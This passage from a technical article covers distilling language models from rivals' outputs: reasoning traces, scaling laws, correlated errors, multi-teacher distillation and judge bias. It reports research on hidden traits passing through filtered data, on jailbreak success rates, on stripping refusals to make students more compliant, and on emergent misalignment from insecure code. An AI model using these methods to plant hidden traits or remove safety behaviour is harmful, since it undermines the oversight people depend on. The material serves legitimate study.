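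With traces, too, the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B, an open-weight Qwen model, than from DeepSeek-R1, which itself scored higher on the tests. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, using 10,000 traces from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at the tasks, but its student did worst, averaging 11.9% on three agent benchmarks, against 18.2% for the student of a compressed version of GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model. This may be partly because OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning. A developer who wants good traces doesn't necessarily need a rival's best closed model, as Lambert also says in his natolambert post.

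Reinforcement learning sometimes teaches a model more than copying does. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters learned less from a teacher's traces than from reinforcement learning, even when the teacher had eight attempts at each question and the researchers kept only a correct one. DeepSeek's result therefore depends on its particular teacher, data and student.

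### Why traces teach more than answers

How much would a student learn if it saw the same teacher's answers without the reasoning? *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) includes this comparison for two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
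|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

Part of the difference comes from how the students answer questions after training. Suppose the problem is to find a customer's change from £20 after buying 18 pens, which cost £2 for a pack of three. A student trained on bare answers learns to write "£8" immediately, so it has to do all the arithmetic within the fixed amount of computation that produces one token. A student trained on traces writes that 18 pens are 6 packs, that 6 packs cost £12, and that £20 minus £12 is £8. It can use the lines it has already written to predict the next, so it only has to take a small step at a time.

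If the student had a 5% chance of guessing the answer outright but a 90% chance of getting each of three small steps right, it would succeed about 73% of the time by working through the steps (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The other part of the difference is in what the loss can teach. With $s$ as the problem, $z$ as the reasoning and $y$ as the answer, the loss on a full trace is

$$-\log p(z, y \mid s) = -\sum_{j} \log p(z_j \mid s, z_{<j}) \;-\; \log p(y \mid s, z)$$

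while the loss on a bare answer is only $-\log p(y \mid s)$. The sum gives the student a correction at every token of the reasoning. If the student would have subtracted before multiplying, the error shows up at that exact point, whereas a wrong final answer gives no hint of where the mistake was. The steps are also more reusable than the answer. "£8" is correct for very few problems, but dividing a total into packs works for many.

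If traces mainly teach methods, an incorrect final answer shouldn't do much harm, and the evidence supports this. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that students trained only on traces with wrong final answers remained competitive with students trained on correct ones. The result held for another family of teacher models and for science questions. Guha and colleagues also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none gave a significant improvement. However, a trace with a wrong answer may still contain mostly sound steps.

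It is less clear whether the student acquires a new ability or just gets better at using one it already had. One test is to let a model attempt each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which shows what the model can do even if it rarely does it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7B student of DeepSeek-R1 consistently beat its base model on this test, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed within the range of problems the base model could already solve. The traces apparently gave the student methods that it would hardly ever have found by itself.

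### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Those new methods are why developers often use copied traces before reinforcement learning. Under the formula for grades in the previous section, the student learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, because all the scores equal their mean and every weight is zero. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, gives this as the reason for starting with a teacher's traces on the hardest examples.

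Suppose a student model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 tries and gets eight attempts per round. The chance of at least one success in a round is 0.8%, so more than 99 rounds in 100 give it no success to learn from. If training on copied traces first raises its success rate to 20%, the chance of at least one success in a round rises to 83%.

Raoof and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three agent benchmarks. Without further training, it averaged 2.7%. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to 3.6%, and training on copied traces alone raised it to 15.1%. Training on copied traces followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 21.7%.

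Starting with copied outputs can help less than this, however. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), which trained models to search for information, it left the final score about the same but kept training stable. Models trained without it sometimes collapsed into writing garbled commands. Too much copying can also hurt. *SPEAR* (2026) divided a fixed set of mathematics problems between copying and later reinforcement learning, and a 4B student did best when 30% of the problems went to copying. With a much larger share, it probably stuck too closely to the teacher's solutions to explore its own.

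*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports a clearer failure. A 4B model that had first copied an expert's solutions outscored the base model on the training tasks during reinforcement learning, but ended up no better on new tasks. The paper suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified. This gives some support to Microsoft AI's argument that ability learned by imitation is less robust, though the gains in Raoof and colleagues' experiment show that the problem isn't inevitable.

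### When distilling takes less computing

DeepSeek described distillation as economical, but its comparison with reinforcement learning left out the cost of training R1. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation is cheaper once such costs count. At Apple, they trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. In a slightly condensed form, it is

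$$L_S = L_T + g(L_T, \tilde{L}_S)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the losses of the student and teacher on ordinary text, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The remaining letters in the bracket are constants fitted to the experiments. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data, so a very capable student ends up with its teacher's loss. The factor $g$ depends on how the teacher compares with $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss that the student would reach by training on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises $g$, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Beyond some point the second effect is stronger, which matches the earlier observation that a better teacher can produce a worse student.

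How much compute a developer saves by using a teacher model's outputs depends on whether it must train and run the teacher itself. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Running a 7-billion-parameter teacher over the same tokens adds $1.4 \times 10^{21}$. If the developer must first train that teacher on 140 billion tokens, that adds another $5.9 \times 10^{21}$. The total is 13 times the compute for the student's own training, enough to train the student on 1.3 trillion tokens of ordinary text instead.

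Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats direct training only when the teacher already exists or has other uses that justify training it, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data and computing power, direct training always matches distillation.

A developer who copies a rival's model meets the condition about the teacher, because the rival has already paid to train it. But the exact thresholds don't carry over to this case. Apple's students matched the teacher's full probabilities throughout their initial training, whereas customers of a closed model mostly get text, at a price per token. And the formula predicts loss on ordinary web text, which is only loosely related to the ability to solve competition problems.

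### Names and errors

Copied text also contains things the developer may not want, most conspicuously the teacher's name. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert explains in the natolambert post that training to predict the next token makes a student reproduce groups of tokens that recur in its data. If the teacher's name appears in its traces, that name is the most likely continuation when someone asks the student who it is. He thinks this comes mainly from reasoning text and would probably not happen in a student trained without it. But a wrong name is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the web is full of conversations with chatbots.

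The student can inherit factual errors and biases in the same way, and copying can even create errors that the teacher didn't make. Gudibande and colleagues repeat an argument for this by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Suppose the teacher correctly gives the birth year of an obscure composer who wasn't in the student's earlier training data. Training on that answer pushes the student to state a year confidently, although it hasn't learned anything that supports one. After enough examples like this, the student has learned to give a plausible year for any composer, even when it has to guess.

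Some faults spread well beyond the subject of the copied text. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. A developer who trains a model on copied programs without checking them could therefore make it behave badly outside programming too.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's outputs can inherit an unwanted trait even if the developer deletes every example that mentions it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in work released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, which started from the same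 base model but was never given the instruction about owls, often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

One proposed explanation for how a list of numbers can pass on a liking for owls is that a neural network's outputs share parameters, so a change that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers slightly more likely. When a student with the same starting parameters learns to produce those numbers, the easiest adjustment makes "owl" more likely too. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's output moves such a student in the teacher's direction, whatever that output is about.

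Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that much of the signal can come from how often each number appears. They generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies as in the biased teacher's output. In small Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models, another open family, the lists passed on only 5% to 36%, so the order and context of the numbers must matter more there.

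If the effect depends on a match between the teacher's parameters and the student's, it should weaken when the two start from different bases. Tang and colleagues tested this by changing one shared property at a time. For each pair of models, they trained students on a biased teacher's numbers and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, among those students that scored higher than every control:

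| Relation between teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. In one exception, a student that differed from its teacher in both respects gained 61 points, although the strongest results between different Pythia models often followed unusually long training that also damaged the student's command of language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters, in either direction, for any of three animals.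 For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, Qwen named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before.

Even when the teacher and student share a base model, researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. They also found that it depends heavily on context. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". The student then named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that instruction, but only 0.9% of the time under Qwen's usual instruction.

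*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later corrected the claim about LoRA. When the size of the training steps was adjusted separately for each size of add-on, the smallest add-ons passed on the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the student with all its parameters trained. Full training could transmit the preference too, but needed orders of magnitude more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer with full training in a small Pythia model. A developer copying millions of answers therefore can't rely on full training to block hidden traits if the student and teacher have the same base.

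A rival lab that trains its own base model and copies text from Claude or GPT faces much less of this risk, because any hidden signal in the text was shaped by parameters that the lab's model doesn't share. The risk is greater when two companies build on the same open-weight Qwen model and one trains on the other's answers. No experiment here settles what happens when a large student learns from a closed frontier teacher with a different base model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) paired only models from the same checkpoint and leaves that case to future work.

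A rival's student model with a different base can also pick up a teacher's leanings from the meaning of ordinary prose, even when it would learn nothing from the teacher's numbers. In experiments known as phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary questions. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the subject and had another model look for subtler signs. The preference still passed to students from other model families. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the filtered answers had kept faint traces of the preference, which people and models could often identify by reading them.

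Having different base models matters even less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. When Tang and colleagues tried on-policy distillation with the teacher's full probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations. The students' text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities still included "bear" as a possible continuation. Customers of closed models can't normally use this method, so the finding matters mostly for labs that distil open-weight models or their own.

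### Whether safety behaviour survives

The early imitators picked up ChatGPT's safety behaviour along with its style. Gudibande and colleagues prompted their student models with sentence openings that tend to lead language models to produce offensive text. The more ChatGPT output a student had trained on, the less toxic its continuations were, because it had learned to decline in much the same way as ChatGPT. They saw imitation as a cheap way for a developer with a good base model to avoid paying people to write examples of safe behaviour.

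Models trained on reasoning traces seem to inherit less of their teacher's safety training than models trained on shared chatbot conversations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making traces harder to copy, cites two studies for the claim that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety training. The difference probably comes from the training data. The ChatGPT conversations that people shared online included awkward requests and refusals, while a million traces about algebra and programming contain almost no refusals. A copier can also delete refusals before training to make the student more compliant, or collect more of them to make it more cautious.

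Some of a teacher's safety comes from systems outside the model. DeepSeek tested R1 on harmful requests, asked either directly or through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. R1 alone gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of the direct requests and 85.9% of the jailbreaks. DeepSeek's own service adds a second model that reviews suspicious conversations and withdraws bad answers, which reduced those rates to 8.5% and 4.3%. A student trained on R1's answers doesn't inherit the reviewer, so whoever deploys the student has to build another one.

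## The technical case for using several models

A student model trained on a single teacher model takes on its mistakes and habits, and nothing else in the data corrects them. The usual argument for using several models is that they differ in three useful ways. They make different mistakes, so a developer can catch errors by keeping only what several of them agree on. They write differently, so their combined data is more varied. And they have different strengths, so each task can go to whichever model does it best. The argument applies both to copying rivals' outputs and to using rivals to help make training data, since a developer can combine several models' answers as easily as their grades. These differences are real to some extent, but the leading models are more alike than the argument implies.

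### What a vote is worth

Suppose three models check whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and each gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The first term is the chance that all three checkers are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are, which can happen in three ways. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, so voting has roughly half the error rate of a single checker.

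Now suppose that in 60% of cases all three simply share one verdict, perhaps because they learned the same misconception from the same web pages. In those cases the vote is no better than one checker, and only in the other 40% do the models judge independently:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.896 = 0.838$$

The two extra checkers now add 3.8 percentage points instead of 9.6.

Overlap does more damage when a developer accepts a verdict only if all three models agree. Independent checkers agree in 52% of cases, and 98.5% of those verdicts are right. Checkers with the 60% overlap agree in 81% of cases, but only 85% of those verdicts are right, so their unanimous verdicts are wrong about ten times as often. A developer who looked only at how often the checkers agreed would think the second group was better.

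### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers keeps two models from looking alike merely because both are good.

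| Leaderboard | Average pair chose the same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, including people. Still, the overlap is large, and choosing models from different companies does little to reduce it. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although no public statement connects them.

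Whether two models make the same mistakes depends more on their accuracy than on which companies made them. In the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies share a wrong answer about 60% of the time, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity. This makes choosing checkers harder, because the most accurate models are the natural choice but also the most likely to err together. Part of the trend may be harmless, because where the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer and the leaderboard will count it as a shared mistake.

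The 60% on Helm is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. It doesn't measure how often they err on the same question, so it isn't comparable to the 60% in the voting example. A third dataset offers a closer comparison. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, labelled 450 of the pairings by hand, and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The voting example uses a correlation of 0.6 between any two checkers' errors, which is therefore realistic for grading that calls for judgement. The true figure may be somewhat lower than 0.65, because when the human rating is wrong, every model appears to err in the same direction.

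Even a reliable vote may not produce a better student. Agreement with the majority was one of the answer filters that Guha and colleagues tried without success. In a test on mathematics data, they generated 63,200 answers and kept half. The student averaged 41.6% across their benchmarks when they chose that half at random, and 40.0% when they chose answers that a GPT model had verified. This fits the finding that reasoning traces with wrong answers still teach useful methods. Voting is probably more useful when the student learns directly from the verdict, as when it decides the reward in reinforcement learning.

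### How different the text is

If models shared mistakes but wrote very differently, mixing their text could still make the data more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how differently models write. They took 100 requests with no single right answer from real users' conversations and collected 50 replies to each from every model. They report results for 25 models in detail. They scored how similar two replies were in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated replies to 1 for identical ones.

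Single models repeated themselves a great deal. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between replies was above 0.8. Replies from two different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, so a second model seems to add only a little variety. The average for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81, and both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity if their training overlaps.

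These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a low score would be. Jiang and colleagues gave replies to unrelated requests as a reference point, and by that standard any two replies on the same subject look alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison, using replies that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Scores at the lower end of the range for different models are therefore about what replies with different ideas would get. Some sameness remains, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish the effect, but they don't claim to have disproved it.

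In one experiment, 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river. Much of the remaining variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among replies that gave only one, the river's share was 85%. A developer who pooled the outputs of all 15 models would therefore have a dataset dominated by one metaphor. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this is close to a worst case. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, and it is cheaper than paying another provider.

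Variety can also come at the expense of quality. Guha and colleagues ranked sources of programming questions by how well students trained on them performed. They then built datasets of 31,600 questions from the best one, two, four, eight or 16 sources, in equal shares. These are the students' average scores, in percent:

| Number of question sources | Programming tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|
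| 1 | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 27.3 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 38.6 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 37.0 |
| 16 | 20.8 | 36.4 |

In mathematics and science, too, one or two sources worked best. The sources included forums and textbooks as well as models, so this isn't a direct test of mixing models, but the same problem would arise there, because each source added after the best few is worse and, at a fixed dataset size, displaces better material. Guha and colleagues got varied answers another way, by asking the same teacher each question up to 16 times. For a dataset of the same size, fewer questions with several answers each worked about as well as more questions with one answer each, and sometimes better.

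### Training on model output again and again

A small loss of variety matters more if it accumulates. When each new model trains on text from earlier ones, rare content can gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers uses an unusual but valid method, and a developer trains the next model solely on 1,000 of the first model's answers. The chance that none of them uses the method is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, and the next model would then have no example of it to learn from. Each further round of training carries another risk of losing the method. If every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly and generates 1,000 answers for its successor, the chance that the method is lost is 53% after two rounds and 73% after five.

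Collecting the 1,000 answers from three models instead of one protects rare content only to the extent that the models have lost different things. If all three use the method once in 1,000 answers, the chance of losing it in the first round is still 37%. If one model uses it three times in 1,000 and the other two never do, a developer who picks one of the three at random has a 68% chance of losing the method, and an equal mixture reduces this to 37%. The similarities between current models suggest that they have often lost the same things.

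The protection is also temporary. If the next generation of models all train on the same mixture, they become alike, and later rounds of training lose rare content as before. A mixture of models cannot restore content that every model has dropped, but new text written by people can.

This arithmetic is much simpler than real training, which uses far more data and rarely relies on model output alone. Jiang and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues both measured the models at one moment, so their results don't show how fast a chain of real models would lose variety or how much a mixture would slow the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, describes a precaution that doesn't depend on the number of sources. The engineers filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of their web data to reduce the risk of collapse.

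### A different teacher for each subject

The case for using several models also assumes that they have different strengths. The model that scores highest in a subject is often not the best teacher, so to choose a model for each subject, a developer has to train a student model on each candidate's answers and compare the students.

Guha and colleagues did this with three open-weight reasoning models. The figures are average percentages on tests in the same subject as the training data:

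| Teacher | Student trained on its programming answers | Student trained on its mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.5 | 49.0 |

QwQ-32B produced the best students in programming, mathematics and science, so assigning different teachers to different subjects would have gained nothing. QwQ-32B was the better teacher even though DeepSeek-R1 outscored it by 9 points on CodeElo, a programming benchmark, and by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of difficult science and mathematics questions. Splitting the work equally among the three teachers would have meant taking a third of the programming data from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose student solved almost nothing.

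One sign that a mixture might help was that the student trained on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics answers scored 14.9% on the programming tests, against 10.9% for the one trained on QwQ-32B's. The better teacher for a subject can be the worse one for skills the student picks up incidentally. With more teachers and subjects, the best teacher would probably differ between subjects more often, but finding it takes a training run for each combination of teacher and subject.

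### Nine teachers for one model

Several labs use a different teacher for each subject, but they train these specialists themselves and then combine them in one student. They do this because reinforcement learning on one skill tends to erode others, which makes it hard to train a single model to be good at everything. The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which the Chinese company Xiaomi named in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

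*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage procedure. The engineers first fine-tune a base model on a broad set of examples. They then use reinforcement learning to train a copy of that model as a specialist in each field. Finally, they use the model from the first stage as the student. It answers prompts from every field, and for each answer the specialist in that field computes the probability it would have given each token.

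DeepSeek gives the training objective for V4 as a weighted sum over the specialists:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_i), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_i) = \sum_{k \in V} p(k) \log \frac{p(k)}{q_i(k)}$$

Here $p(k)$ is the student's probability for token $k$ at some position in its own text, $q_i(k)$ is specialist $i$'s probability for the same token, $w_i$ is that specialist's weight, $N$ is the number of specialists and $V$ is the vocabulary. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows quickly when the student gives a high probability to a token to which the specialist gives a low one. In the earlier tea example, the divergence from the teacher is 0.02 for student A, which had "mug" as its second choice, and 0.38 for student B, which preferred "hat".

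Taken literally, the sum would blend all the specialists on every prompt, which works badly when they disagree. Suppose a mathematics specialist begins its replies with a calculation 90% of the time and a writing specialist does so 1% of the time. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the student begins with a calculation 23% of the time, which suits neither kind of question. In practice, the student usually learns from one specialist at a time. DeepSeek describes the student as learning from whichever specialist is relevant to the task. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending each prompt to exactly one of twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes doing the same with seven.

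DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models for V4, and the method entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous recipe. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI trained nine in-house for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three fields (general use, agentic tasks and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Xiaomi's page for its later model, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, mentions specialists in mathematics, safety and tool use.

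Ma and colleagues compared the method with its alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using three skills: mathematics, following instructions and repairing software. On their scale, 0 is the student's performance before the specialists' skills are added, and 1 is each specialist's performance in its own field.

| Way of combining the skills | Score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.94 |
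| Reinforcement learning on all three skills together | 0.88 |
| Adding up the changes in the specialists' parameters | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on text written by the specialists | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one skill after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |

The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The student beat the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks and fell slightly short on the other two. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, while the specialist scored 93.9%.

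A student trained only to match its teachers can't become much better than they are. Xiaomi addressed this in its later MiMo-V2.5 models. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the training signal for each token also includes a reward for the outcome of the whole attempt, so the student can learn from solutions to which its teacher assigns a low probability. The teachers include a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting when the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

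### When the teacher comes from outside

These results are weak evidence for mixing rivals' models, though they are sometimes taken to show that many teachers are better than one. The specialist teachers are too closely related. As Hugging Face points out, they are usually no bigger than the student and were trained from the same base model. They differ mainly in the tasks they were trained on.

Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters. They kept the specialists for instructions and software but replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. They tried two versions of the loss, one using the teacher's probability for only the token the student generated, and the other using the teacher's probabilities for its 64 most likely tokens.

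| Mathematics teacher | Version of the loss | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student beforehand) | – | 45.4 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Specialist from the same base | Written token | 51.5 | 65.3 | 0.94 |
| Specialist from the same base | Top 64 tokens | 51.8 | 64.8 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Written token | 45.6 | 51.6 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Top 64 tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.19 |

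With the stronger outside teacher, the student learned no mathematics in one version and forgot nearly all of it in the other. The divergence between student and teacher was about five times as large at the start, 0.19 compared with 0.04. Because the outside teacher gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, most of the feedback was negative, and the student's answers narrowed to a few patterns. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) attributes the poor fit of larger teachers to differences in initial training and in how they split text into tokens. A rival company's model would normally differ from the student in both respects, and by more than two Qwen3 models differ from each other.

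This test used one outside teacher and settings that Ma and colleagues had chosen for their own specialists, so it doesn't rule out the practice. Alibaba's success with a larger teacher for its small Qwen3 models, mentioned earlier, is evidence in its favor. A light round of fine-tuning may also help. According to *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), engineers do this before the student begins to write for itself when the teachers come from separate pipelines.

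Customers of closed models can rarely use the on-policy method, because they can't get the probabilities it needs. They can instead fine-tune on several models' text. When the teachers are in-house specialists, this works better than the score of 0.82 suggests. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* cites a study in which carefully tuned training on fixed text matched the on-policy method. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists have stayed close to the student. Fine-tuning on text also takes far less processor time. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports 26 hours for fine-tuning and 383 for the on-policy method on one set of tasks, and 18 and 416 on another. These figures exclude the time spent generating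 the teachers' text.

Ma and colleagues did use outside models before there were any specialists. Their broad round of fine-tuning included instruction-following answers written by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and software repairs written by other open models. This divided the work between models through plain text, as the argument for several models recommends. But they didn't train a second student on one outside model's answers for everything, so their results don't show whether dividing the work helped.

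## What a model used as a judge passes on

Using a rival model to grade answers transfers much less of its knowledge than copying its answers does, but it can still transfer the model's preferences. Judge models score some kinds of answer higher for reasons unrelated to quality, and training on those scores teaches the new model to produce those kinds of answer.

### How much a grade can carry

By the earlier estimate of one bit per token, a thousand-token answer carries 1,000 bits. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, and a score from one to ten carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3. If all 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek had been scores from one to ten, they would have carried no more information than about 500 answers of that length.

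Most grades carry less than the maximum, because a predictable grade tells the student little. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the useful information in $k$ attempts at a task at $k$ times the entropy of the reward. For pass-or-fail grades the entropy is

$$H(R) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the share of attempts that pass. Eight attempts carry 8 bits if half of them pass, but only 3.8 bits if 90% do.

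These counts exaggerate the gap between copying and grading, since many of the bits in a written answer concern incidental wording. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much a small add-on to a model stored when trained to the same accuracy by two methods. The add-on stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples with supervised fine-tuning, and about 57 with reinforcement learning. The ratio, roughly three to one, might differ for long answers, because the reward in this test checked only whether an answer began with the right target.

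Passing on a preference also takes very few bits. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of equally good answers and picks the one with a numbered list about 600 times. If it had no preference, the chance of lists winning more than 550 times would be less than 1 in 1,000. The verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits in total, no more than one long answer, but they are ample evidence that lists score better.

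### How scores reshape the student

Developers usually penalise the student for drifting too far from the model it started as. Without a penalty, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the student can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit the judge's errors. Training then looks for the model $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[r(s,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

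The first term is the average reward $r$ for the model's answers $y$ to a task $s$. The second is the divergence from the starting model $p_0$, multiplied by $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a derivation of the best possible model:

$$p^*(y \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\; p_0(y \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(s)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. Training can't change the first part, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the maximum comes when $p$ equals $p^*$.

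The new model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. If two equally likely answers score 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$, then $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for the first and 1 for the second, so their probabilities move from 50% each to about 88% and 12%.

Now suppose the answers are equally good, but the judge scores one 0.1 higher because it opens with a compliment. That answer's probability rises only to 55%. If the developer trains the resulting model again with the same judge, the odds go up by the same factor each time. After ten rounds the split is 88% to 12%, which is what a one-point preference would produce in a single round. The preference accumulates because it is consistent, whereas a judge's random errors tend to cancel over many answers.

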